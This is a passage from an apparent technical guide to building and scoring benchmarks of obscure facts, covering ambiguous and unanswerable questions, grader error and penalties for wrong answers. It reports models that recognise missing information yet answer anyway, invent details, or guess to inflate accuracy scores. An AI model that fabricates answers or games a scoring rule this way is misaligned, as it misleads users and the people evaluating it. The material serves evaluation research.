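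Some questions are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer. "Who built Salem Chapel in Askerfold?" is one if no record survives. This kind is the hardest to label, because the builder's name may be in an archive that the question writer never opened. Asai and Choi sometimes searched dozens of web pages without finding an answer, more often for languages with little text online. A failed search doesn't prove that no answer exists, however. A local historian's statement that the builder is unknown is better evidence.

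Even careful writers sometimes label answerable questions as unanswerable. Rajpurkar and colleagues found 7 such errors in the 100 questions they inspected. In a benchmark of obscure facts, these errors would penalise a model for answering correctly. A second person with access to the sources should therefore try to answer every question that the writer has labelled unanswerable.

### Making a question ambiguous

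Min and colleagues built AmbigNQ, the first large set of ambiguous questions, from 14,042 questions that people had already asked Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question, and more than half of the questions in the development and test sets had more than one plausible answer. One question was about when the first Harry Potter film came out. Its ambiguity becomes apparent only when one learns that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November.

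They sorted 100 of the ambiguous questions by cause. Some had several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The chapel examples here are invented.

| What is unclear | Share | Chapel example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | When did Bethel open? (first service or formal dedication) |
| Which property | 27% | How many seats did Bethel have? (with or without the gallery) |
| Which person or thing | 23% | When did the chapel in Askerfold open? |
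| What type of answer | 16% | Who sang at Bethel's reopening? (the choir or its soloist) |
| What time | 13% | When is the next anniversary service? |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was minister and organist in 1900? |

The first row shows that a question meant to be answerable can be ambiguous. If Bethel Chapel held its first service in December 1868 and its dedication in January 1869, "In what year did Bethel Chapel open?" has two defensible answers. The writer would have to ask for the year of the first service.

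*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to make a clear question ambiguous. The first is to remove the phrase that limits it to a single answer, such as a year, a place or an edition number. The second is to replace the subject with a name that several well-known things share. In both cases, the writer should confirm from the sources that at least two readings have different answers. For example, removing "Bethel" from a question about when a village's Bethel chapel opened would not make it ambiguous if the village had only one chapel, or two that opened in the same year.

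Disagreement between annotators is a useful sign of ambiguity that the question writer missed. In the Google data that Min and colleagues started from, pairs of annotators gave the same answer only 49.2% of the time, largely because the questions were ambiguous. Some of the disagreement was only in wording, because answers had to be identical to match, so "Michael Jordan" would not have matched "Michael Jeffrey Jordan".

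A benchmark writer can have two or three people answer each question separately, using the same sources. If their answers differ, someone checks the evidence. Two well-supported answers suggest that the question is ambiguous, while one supported answer and one mistake suggest that it is answerable but was hard to look up. Agreement is weaker evidence, since everyone may settle on the same obvious reading. It helps to ask annotators for every answer they can defend, as Min and colleagues did. Two annotators' lists still often differed, with an overlap score of 60.8 out of 100, and reviewers changed the annotations for 24% of questions.

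Annotators also disagree about whether a question has an answer. Asai and Choi report that pairs of annotators agreed about this 78.9% of the time on the Google queries. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) introduced SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Three annotators judged 2,858 candidates for the unanswerable part, and the researchers kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. Dropping every disputed item gives cleaner labels but may remove the subtler questions.

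### Why the items come in pairs

If the unanswerable questions were about chapels and the answerable ones about railway stations, a model could seem to recognise unanswerable questions when it was only more cautious about chapels. Matched pairs prevent this by keeping the subject, difficulty and most of the wording the same.

Published benchmarks differ in how closely they match answerable and unanswerable questions. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) takes 800 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. This controls for the topic, but the two questions may ask about quite different things. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) matches items more closely by deleting one example from a solvable linguistic puzzle to make it unsolvable. The Arctic benchmark keeps the question the same and replaces the correct option with a wrong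 one. The question's wording then can't reveal whether it is answerable, but a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell that the correct option is missing.

Pairs also expose a model that treats every question alike. On a balanced set, a model that always abstains gets half of the items right without distinguishing between them. *Dr. No* (2026) uses dual accuracy, which gives credit for a pair only if the model answers the solvable item correctly and abstains on the other, so a model that always abstains scores zero. In unfamiliar domains, however, a low dual accuracy is hard to interpret, because a model that has no information about Bethel and abstains on both questions also scores zero, though it has invented nothing.

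### When the wording gives the label away

Without matched pairs, a question's wording can reveal whether it is answerable, as happened in SelfAware. Its unanswerable questions came from websites such as Quora, and its answerable ones from three existing datasets. The researchers chose answerable questions that were close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but differences in wording remained. Wagner trained a simple classifier only on the words in each question, ignoring their order. It scored 0.87 at predicting whether a question was answerable, where 0.5 is guessing.

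That result changes how we should read other scores on SelfAware. Most of the five models' apparent ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones was specific to that dataset. Probes trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, but between 0.69 and 0.73 when Wagner repeated the test on the Reddit questions, where sound and false premises come from the same forum. The word classifier fell to 0.59 there.

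Researchers can check whether the wording of a new benchmark's questions reveals which ones are answerable by training a classifier on the question text alone and testing it on held-out questions. A word-count model will catch telltale vocabulary, and a small language model can also catch patterns of phrasing. Both questions in a pair should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier could learn that one question about Bethel is answerable and wrongly predict the same for the other, which would lower its score and hide a leak.

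The score should be compared with what a classifier could achieve by always choosing the commoner label. Asai and Choi's results show why:

| Dataset | Always choosing the commoner label | Question-only classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% | 13.0 points |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 58.9% | 72.7% | 13.8 points |
| TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages) | 58.2% | 70.2% | 12.0 points |

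They found the 63% surprisingly low and credited the crowdworkers with writing unanswerable questions that resembled answerable ones. But the gain over the simple strategy is about the same for all three datasets. On 200 test questions split evenly between two labels, a classifier that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57%, so a score of 63% is cause for concern but 55% is not.

Matched pairs don't guarantee a low score. If every unanswerable item asks when a chapel reopened and no answerable item does, the single word "reopen" gives the label away, and changing as little as possible makes the clue easier to learn. The remedy is to use the same wording with different labels. Suppose another invented village, Coldmere, had one chapel, Zion, which closed and then reopened in 1952:

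| Wording | Askerfold | Coldmere |
|---|---|---|
| When did [named chapel] reopen? | Unanswerable for Bethel | Answerable for Zion |
| When did the chapel open? | Ambiguous | Answerable |
| When did [named chapel] open? | Answerable for Bethel | Unanswerable for an invented Ebenezer |

A classifier would now need information about the villages to predict the label. The writer should keep the labels roughly balanced within each wording and each distance band, because a clue that appears only in the far band would distort the comparison between bands.

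Some clues that a question is unanswerable are legitimate. Asai and Choi looked at 50 Google queries that both the question-only classifier and a full system had classified correctly, and 32% were obviously too vague or not valid questions. A classifier that flags "Who won?" is detecting a real fault, because the question lacks the information needed to answer it. The clues to remove are those that only happen to accompany unanswerable questions, such as greater length.

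### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of these abilities, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets, selected 17 and added three of their own. They made the new ones from mathematics and science tests by removing everything before the final question in each problem. They left out a version of the Google queries because many could be answered without the supporting text.

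The benchmark groups its questions by six reasons to abstain, only some of which fit the item types used here.

| Reason to abstain | What is wrong | Item type |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer | Unanswerable |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Unanswerable |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a needed detail | Unanswerable |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | Usually ambiguous |
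| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | None |
| Stale | The answer changed after the model's training | None |

Subjective questions have no answer key, so they don't belong in a benchmark of obscure facts. Stale questions have the labelling problem described above. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the October and December 2024 versions of a regularly updated dataset and labelled a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed. That label is wrong for a model that learned the newer answer in training.

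The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, all now old. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Another model judged each response and counted it as an abstention if it asked a clarifying question, answered several readings of the question or corrected a false premise. Because "I don't know" also counted, the scores don't show how often models identified what was wrong with a question.

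No model did consistently well. Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average, 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 69%. Size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 scoring 66% at 8 billion parameters, 64% at 70 billion and 68% at 405 billion. The type of question mattered far more. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never abstained on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. The models also rarely abstained on answerable questions.

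The best-known finding is that training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average. It comes from comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

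Abstention fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, an average of 24 points, or about a third in relative terms. The reasoning models also did worse on underspecified mathematics and science problems, the kind of subject they had trained on, and often invented the missing details. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell.

Two models are limited evidence for a general claim about reasoning. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored 66%, close to GPT-4o. A different kind of training that rewards verifiably correct answers lowered abstention by only one or two points in another family of models. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, so the problem was partly that the models didn't treat abstaining as an acceptable response.

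### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer. Liu and colleagues investigated this by testing five open reasoning models on unanswerable mathematics problems. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main comparison.

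In some failures, the model made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the problem. In the others, it kept reasoning until it reached its length limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information. Liu and colleagues interrupted the models partway and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reached its limit, it correctly abstained at one of these interruptions.

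They also trained probes on the models' internal activity, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most of the probes classified more than 80% of problems correctly. The models' activity therefore contained usable information about whether a problem was solvable, even when their final answers did not reflect it. Wagner's results are a reason for some caution, because a probe can pick up differences in wording as well as whether the model has recognized the fault.

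When Liu and colleagues used a probe to monitor the reasoning and steer models towards abstaining, the weakest model's abstention rate rose from 17% to 61% and the strongest's from 54% to 78%. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by less than 2.5 points for four of the five models and rose slightly for the other.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) confirmed the AbstentionBench pattern in newer models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. Reasoning versions again had a larger gap between answering and abstaining than ordinary versions. The researchers also analysed responses from 83 people to 24 of the questions. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models tended to write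 more on the unanswerable ones, although they needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained four small models with a reward for stopping soon after that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first one that identifies missing information. Suppose a model correctly abstains and k is 10. The reward is about 0.92 if the reasoning ends after 12 sentences, but 0.625 if it runs to 40, because three quarters of the reasoning is then redundant.

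The training raised abstention by 14.7% on average according to the paper's abstract, or by 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. Reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. Rewarding correct responses alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points, so the improvement did not come only from rewarding efficiency. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the models learned under either reward that abstaining could be right. The test questions were new but came from the same two benchmarks as the training questions, and the models had only 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. It is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to a question with a false premise about a chapel the model has never heard of.

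## How can answers in obscure domains be graded?

Researchers often use a language model to grade benchmark answers because there can be thousands of them. In an obscure domain, the grader may have no more information than the model it grades. If a model answers that Bethel Chapel in Askerfold opened in 1871, a grader with no information about the village can't detect that the year is wrong, and a web search may find no source to check it against.

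Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that a model grader can agree well with people overall but still grade poorly on questions it could not answer itself. They recommend giving the grader a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4o did with machine-written reference answers.

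Benchmark writers already have reference answers because they wrote the questions from sources. They can compare each model's answer with the correct one in four main ways.

| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a fixed reference | Listing every acceptable form of each answer | Rejects correct answers in unlisted wording |
| Program that computes the truth | Building the database or world it relies on | Misreads answers written in free text |
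| Model grader with the source passage | Finding a passage for every question | Makes errors at rates that vary between domains |
| Domain experts | Often several hundred dollars an hour | Apply different standards |

### Fixed references and programs

The cheapest method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list of reference answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared exact match with human judgments of 141 answers to general-knowledge questions. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, but it rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones (42%) because answers were paraphrased, lists were incomplete and some reference answers were faulty. A looser rule, which accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

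Exact match works best when the answer can take few forms. A year is usually four digits, but a chapel's architect may appear in the records with initials, a middle name or a different spelling. These variants are harder to collect for obscure names, so the list of accepted answers may be less complete in the least familiar domains. A looser rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer would wrongly accept "1871, not 1868" if the reference were 1868.

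Matching can also grade the easy cases. For its search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) tries exact match first and uses a model to grade the answer only if that fails. This saves money, and Feng and colleagues found that answers matching a reference were rarely wrong.

A program can compute the correct answers if the questions come from a database or an invented world. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) built a text adventure in which the game software records whether the player has completed the quest. The player was a language model writing in ordinary English, and a second model translated its messages into game commands. When the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", the second model recorded a final claim that the quest was complete, with 75% confidence. In one series, 11 of 256 final verdicts came from the translating model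 or had an unclear origin. A benchmark can avoid this problem by requiring answers in a fixed format that needs no translation.

### Model graders with the source

A model grader can accept a correct answer in unexpected wording, but even with references it tends to be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which used questions about statutes, a model grader rejected 15% of GPT-4o's correct answers and accepted 3% of its wrong ones. It could reject a true answer for being less specific than the official one.

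Feng and colleagues tested three model graders that saw only the reference answers. On average, the graders withheld 16% to 20% of the credit due to correct answers and gave wrong ones 3% to 7% of full credit. Their own grader, FactForm, also accepts answers that match the reference, but checks the others against a short factual note drawn from Wikipedia. It withheld only 8% of the credit due to correct answers, but gave wrong ones 7% of full credit. FactForm prepares the note from the question alone, so a wrong answer can't steer the search towards evidence that seems to support it. But Wikipedia may have nothing on a village chapel, in which case FactForm sometimes relies on the grader's own knowledge. For obscure domains, it is safer to give the grader the passage the question was written from.

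Asking a model grader whether a passage supports an answer is probably better than asking whether the answer is correct, but people still need to check the grades in both cases. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a policy chatbot for students on a scale from 0 to 2, based on the text the chatbot had retrieved. For whether the text supported the answers, GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 1.67, close to the human average of 1.63. For correctness, it gave 1.44, while people gave 1.24. Its agreement with people on individual answers was only moderate for support and slight for correctness.

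A grader may also ignore a reference that conflicts with its own beliefs. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 models to grade by the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so newer graders may have largely overcome the problem. The effect was also smaller when the replacement was a little-known person, about whom the graders probably had weaker beliefs. The problem may therefore be smaller in obscure domains, but a grader could still reject a correct date from a parish register if a better-known website gives a different one.

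### Domain experts

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that experts should help make a benchmark from the beginning. They also want developers to run it repeatedly while building a model, instead of submitting version after version to a public leaderboard. For example, one team submitted 200 models to an image-recognition contest in 2015, more than all the other entrants combined. Publishing the questions, code and scores would let other researchers check the results.

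Their case study used 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnosis. A political expert helped write the voting questions, but the researchers wrote the medical ones themselves and asked a physician to answer them. Automatic metrics rated the physician's answers as considerably more hallucinated than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. He had made many factual claims without citing sources, as doctors usually do when they talk to patients, and replied "med school" when the researchers pressed him for a source.

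Norman and colleagues conclude that hallucination scores lack validity if experts are absent when the dataset is created. Their evidence supports only the narrower point that a metric based on counting claims and citations doesn't measure whether a doctor is right. The doctor's answers would probably have scored just as badly if he had also written the questions. The broader conclusion is still plausible. For example, a local historian would know that Bethel held its first service in one year and its dedication in the next, and could fix the question before it was used to test any model.

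One reply to the objection that experts are expensive is that hiring them costs little compared with training a model, and many teams can reuse their work for years. This reply is weaker for obscure facts, because later models may learn the answers once they are published. A benchmark could publish its code, grading rules and retired questions while keeping its current questions private.

Experts also disagree, especially about long answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave 1 point objected that the answer left out the decisive section of the law, while another accepted that section as implied. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, experts agree almost perfectly when each criterion is a yes-or-no question. An example would be "Does the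 answer give 1868 as the year of the first service?"

Grading answers in an obscure domain may not require an expert. In *Beyond Case Law*, two of the researchers, who had no specialised legal training, graded answers using the official answers and the relevant documents, and agreed closely with each other. Benchmark writers can therefore save money by having experts settle the reference answers and disputed cases while non-experts do the routine checking.

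### Recognising abstentions

Before grading an answer, researchers have to check whether the model gave one. The simplest way is to search for phrases that typically signal abstention. Zhao and colleagues read 100 responses from each model and compiled a list that includes "I am not familiar with", but also "Unfortunately," and "provide more". The last two are so broad that both correct answers and errors can be counted as abstentions. If models use such phrases more often when they write about obscure subjects, the list will hide more errors in the far band.

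Another way is to tell the model to give either a definite answer or an exact string such as "I don't know". A program can then sort the responses without interpreting them, as long as the model follows the instruction. But offering the option changes how the model behaves. In Bronder's game, the player could at first only declare the quest complete or unreachable, and it made one of those claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added "incomplete" as a third verdict and repeated the same games, the player made a definite claim in 7 and chose "incomplete" in 28. The second set ran later, so a change in the model could explain part of the difference. The instructions about abstaining should therefore be the same in every band.

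A model judge can recognise answers that ask a clarifying question or correct a false premise, which exact string matching would reject. It is less reliable with hedged answers. Lee, Hwang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that model graders favour answers without expressions of uncertainty, so a judge might reject "probably 1868" even when the year is right.

These invented responses to "In what year did Bethel Chapel open?" show where each method can go wrong:

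| Response | Possible mistake | Better label |
|---|---|---|
| "Unfortunately, few records survive, but it opened in 1868." | Phrase list counts it as an abstention | Correct |
| "I don't know, but probably 1871." | Phrase list counts it as an abstention | Wrong |
| "Probably 1868." | Model judge rejects it for hedging | Correct |
| "Either 1868 or 1871." | Search for the reference accepts it | Incomplete |
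| "In the 1860s." | Model judge accepts or rejects it unpredictably | Incomplete |

Asking the model to give the year and its confidence in separate fields prevents most of these mistakes. Researchers should count any remaining incomplete answers separately until they apply a scoring rule fixed in advance.

A grading procedure also needs a rule for uncertain verdicts. In tests of four earlier graders, Feng and colleagues found that verdicts such as "partial" and "cannot judge" were the most likely to change when they reran the grader. Between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. A person should check these answers, because leaving them out would make a model look less accurate than it is, and the distortion would grow if the grader returned "cannot judge" more often in the far band.

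### When grader error grows with distance

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in the near band and 100 in the far band, and gets 20 wrong in each, so distance doesn't affect its accuracy. The grader catches every wrong answer, but it also rejects 5% of the correct answers in the near band and 20% in the far band, perhaps because it is less familiar with the far domain's names.

| | Near band | Far band |
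|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Correct answers the grader rejects | 4 | 16 |
| Errors the grader reports | 24 | 36 |

The benchmark would show errors rising by half, although only the grader's performance changed. The model would also look badly calibrated. If it stated 80% confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated in both bands, but the grader would mark only 64% of its far answers correct.

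An overall audit can miss this. *WildHallucinations* reported an audit in which about a fifth to a quarter of the flagged claims were not mistakes, but it did not separate rare entities from familiar ones. In the example, false alarms make up 17% of reported errors in the near band and 44% in the far band.

A grader that accepts wrong answers causes the opposite problem. If it missed half the errors in the far band and made no other mistakes, it would report only 10, and the model would seem to improve as the questions became more obscure.

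### Checking a sample in every band

Researchers can correct the reported rates if people check some of the answers. Let a be the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and r the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true share of correct answers is t, then

share graded correct = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − r)

Solving for t gives

t = (share graded correct + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

This correction dates from 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the example, r is 1, so the formula gives 0.76/0.95 = 80% in the near band and 0.64/0.80 = 80% in the far band.

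The formula works only if a and r are right for the answers being corrected. If the researchers pooled both bands, the grader would appear to accept 87.5% of correct answers. The corrected error counts would then be about 13 in the near band and 27 in the far band. The false gap would grow from 12 points to 14, so the pooled correction would be worse than none.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real models. He measured grader quality as a + r − 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On answers by Gemma 3 12B, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.40 in mathematics but 0.09 in biology. On answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored 0.52 in mathematics and 0.38 in biology. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and applying the same correction to both models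 put it 33 points behind. These results show that researchers should audit the grader separately for each model, as well as for each band. They do not show that grader error grows with distance, because biology is not an obscure domain.

The audits also have to be large enough. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected its rates separately for each catalogue of products or films. For one catalogue, people had labelled only three examples for estimating one of the grader's error rates, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

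Even a large audit may not make a poor grader worth using. Suppose the grader marks 1,000 answers in each band of the example, and people check another 250 that the grader has also marked. These are the approximate 95% margins of error for the share of correct answers:

| Estimate | Near band | Far band |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's results, corrected by the formula | ±3.8 points | ±6.7 points |
| The 250 human-checked answers alone | ±5.0 points | ±5.0 points |
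| Human-checked answers, adjusted using the grader | ±3.0 points | ±4.0 points |

In the far band, the formula gives a less precise result than ignoring the grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues found the same for all seven graders they tested on human preferences between chatbots, though not on an easier benchmark.

The last row uses PPI++, the method that Fiedler found most dependable. It starts from the human-checked sample and adjusts for luck in which answers people happened to check:

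estimate = share correct in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all other answers − grader's rate on the sample)

Suppose people find that 84% of the far sample is correct. The grader accepts 68% of that sample but 64% of the other answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier. With λ at 0.44, the value that minimises random error here, the estimate falls by 0.44 times the 4-point gap, from 84% to about 82%. λ gets closer to zero as the grader gets worse, so a useless grader barely affects the estimate.

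PPI++ assumes the checked answers are a random sample from the same band and model. Researchers can check difficult cases more often if they weight the results accordingly. Feng and colleagues checked all 167 answers that FactForm and another model grader graded differently, and 233 of the remaining 831. Each of those 233 therefore counted as about 3.6 answers.

The people checking the grader should not see its verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used a form that displayed them, and acknowledges that this may have pulled the checkers' labels towards the grader's. Each checker should also receive answers from every band, because people differ in strictness. When two people and three model graders applied the same rules to 28 passages from Bronder's games, the number each judged to meet the rules ranged from 15 to 26. If the strictest checker handled the whole far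 band, the audit would introduce the same kind of false gap it was meant to remove.

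## How should correct answers, errors and abstentions be scored together?

After grading, researchers have three counts for each model: correct answers, errors and abstentions. They usually summarise these as accuracy, the share of all questions the model got right. Accuracy treats an abstention like an error, so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Kalai and colleagues found a clear case on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared two OpenAI models:

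| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

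The same problem affects any test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. However unsure a model is, at least one answer has some chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none.

### Penalising errors

Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

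p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That break-even probability is the confidence target, t. Rearranging t = L/(1 + L) gives the penalty for any chosen target:

L = t/(1 − t)

A target of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 and 0.9 requires 9. (Kalai and colleagues gave the penalty for 0.75 as 2 in their 2025 preprint, which is a misprint.) A target of 0 requires no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

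Penalising wrong answers more than abstentions is an old idea. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error. Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed that language model benchmarks do the same and state the penalty in the instructions.

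Suppose a benchmark has 100 answerable questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Confidence target | Penalty per error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 |

The models tie at a target of 0.25 because model A attempted 40 more questions than model B and got 10 more right and 30 more wrong. A quarter of those extra attempts succeeded, so they raise model A's score above model B's only if the target is below 0.25. At a target of 0.9, both models score below zero, and a model that abstained on every question would beat them.

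No single target suits every use. As Kalai and colleagues point out, making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up the capacity of a lift. A benchmark can report scores at several targets, as long as the researchers choose them before seeing any results.

Strict targets also make scores less precise. With 100 questions, model B's accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about ±10 points, but the margin for its score at a target of 0.75 is about ±23. Narrowing that to ±5 would take roughly 2,100 questions. Grading mistakes also affect the score more. If the grader rejects one correct answer, the model loses the point it earned and receives the penalty, a total loss of 4 points at a target of 0.75 and 10 points at 0.9.

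Kalai and colleagues use another version of the rule in their Nature paper, giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. At a target of 0.75, model A then scores 60 and model B scores 80. The two versions always rank models in the same order because one is a rescaling of the other, but the gap between A and B shrinks from 80 points to 20. Researchers should therefore state which version they used.

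### Telling models the rule

Researchers can apply these penalties afterwards to any set of graded responses, as in the example. But a model can't adjust its answers to a penalty that isn't in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend an open rubric, where the question comes with its scoring rule.

They tested the effect of this on four leading models of early 2026. They also tried a simple method of reducing hallucination, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree and abstains if they don't. The table shows each model's score out of 100 without and with this check.

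| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score at t = 0.5, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when the prompt stated the penalty, the check raised every model's score. Stating the penalty also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's score at a target of 0.5 from 5 to 18.

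All four models abstained more as the target rose, but not enough. Without the check, they all scored below zero at targets of 0.75 and 0.9.

Smaller models may hardly respond to the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

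Without the extra line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the target rose. The models also made some inconsistent decisions, such as abstaining on a question at a low target and then answering it at a higher one. One version of a model did this on 40% of the questions.

The models misjudged their own chances of being correct, but they also did poorly when they didn't have to estimate the probability. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target.

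A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model followed the scoring rule. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the target, and which questions it answers.

Research on other models also suggests that they do not apply penalties well. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B was given no target and tended to abstain only when its confidence was below about 39%, which would suit a penalty of roughly two thirds of a point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty rose, and their average scores on hard tests fell well below zero. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty did not solve the problem.

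Training a model to follow any target has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which uses the penalty rule as a training reward, describes an earlier attempt that failed. The researchers who made that attempt blamed the noise from varying the target during training. Another group argued that a single model lacks the capacity to do well at every penalty.

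Researchers can apply the confidence target t themselves instead of relying on the model to do it. They ask for an answer and a confidence level, and count the answer as an abstention if the confidence is t or lower. This guarantees that a model never answers more questions at a higher target. However, it measures the model with a filter added, and a user of the plain chatbot would also see the low-confidence answers.

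The filter also needs reliable confidence levels. Moon used P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, and adjusted it using questions with known answers. At a target of 0.75, a filter adjusted on trivia questions from TriviaQA did worse on PopQA, whose subjects range from popular to obscure, than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. An adjustment made on familiar subjects may likewise fail on village chapels.

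### Coverage and selective risk

A penalty score doesn't show whether a model did better by giving more correct answers or by abstaining more often when it would have been wrong. Coverage and selective risk help to separate the two. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Model A has 100% coverage and 40% selective risk. Model B has 60% coverage and a selective risk of 10/60, or about 17%.

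Selective risk is misleading without coverage, because a model that answers only one easy question can have a selective risk of zero. In *WildHallucinations*, Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when Zhao and colleagues ignored abstentions, but GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 ranked first when abstentions counted as failures.

A risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes as a model answers more questions. To draw one, researchers ask for a best guess and a confidence level on every question, including those on which the model would normally abstain. They then sort the answers from most to least confident. Here is an invented example with five questions:

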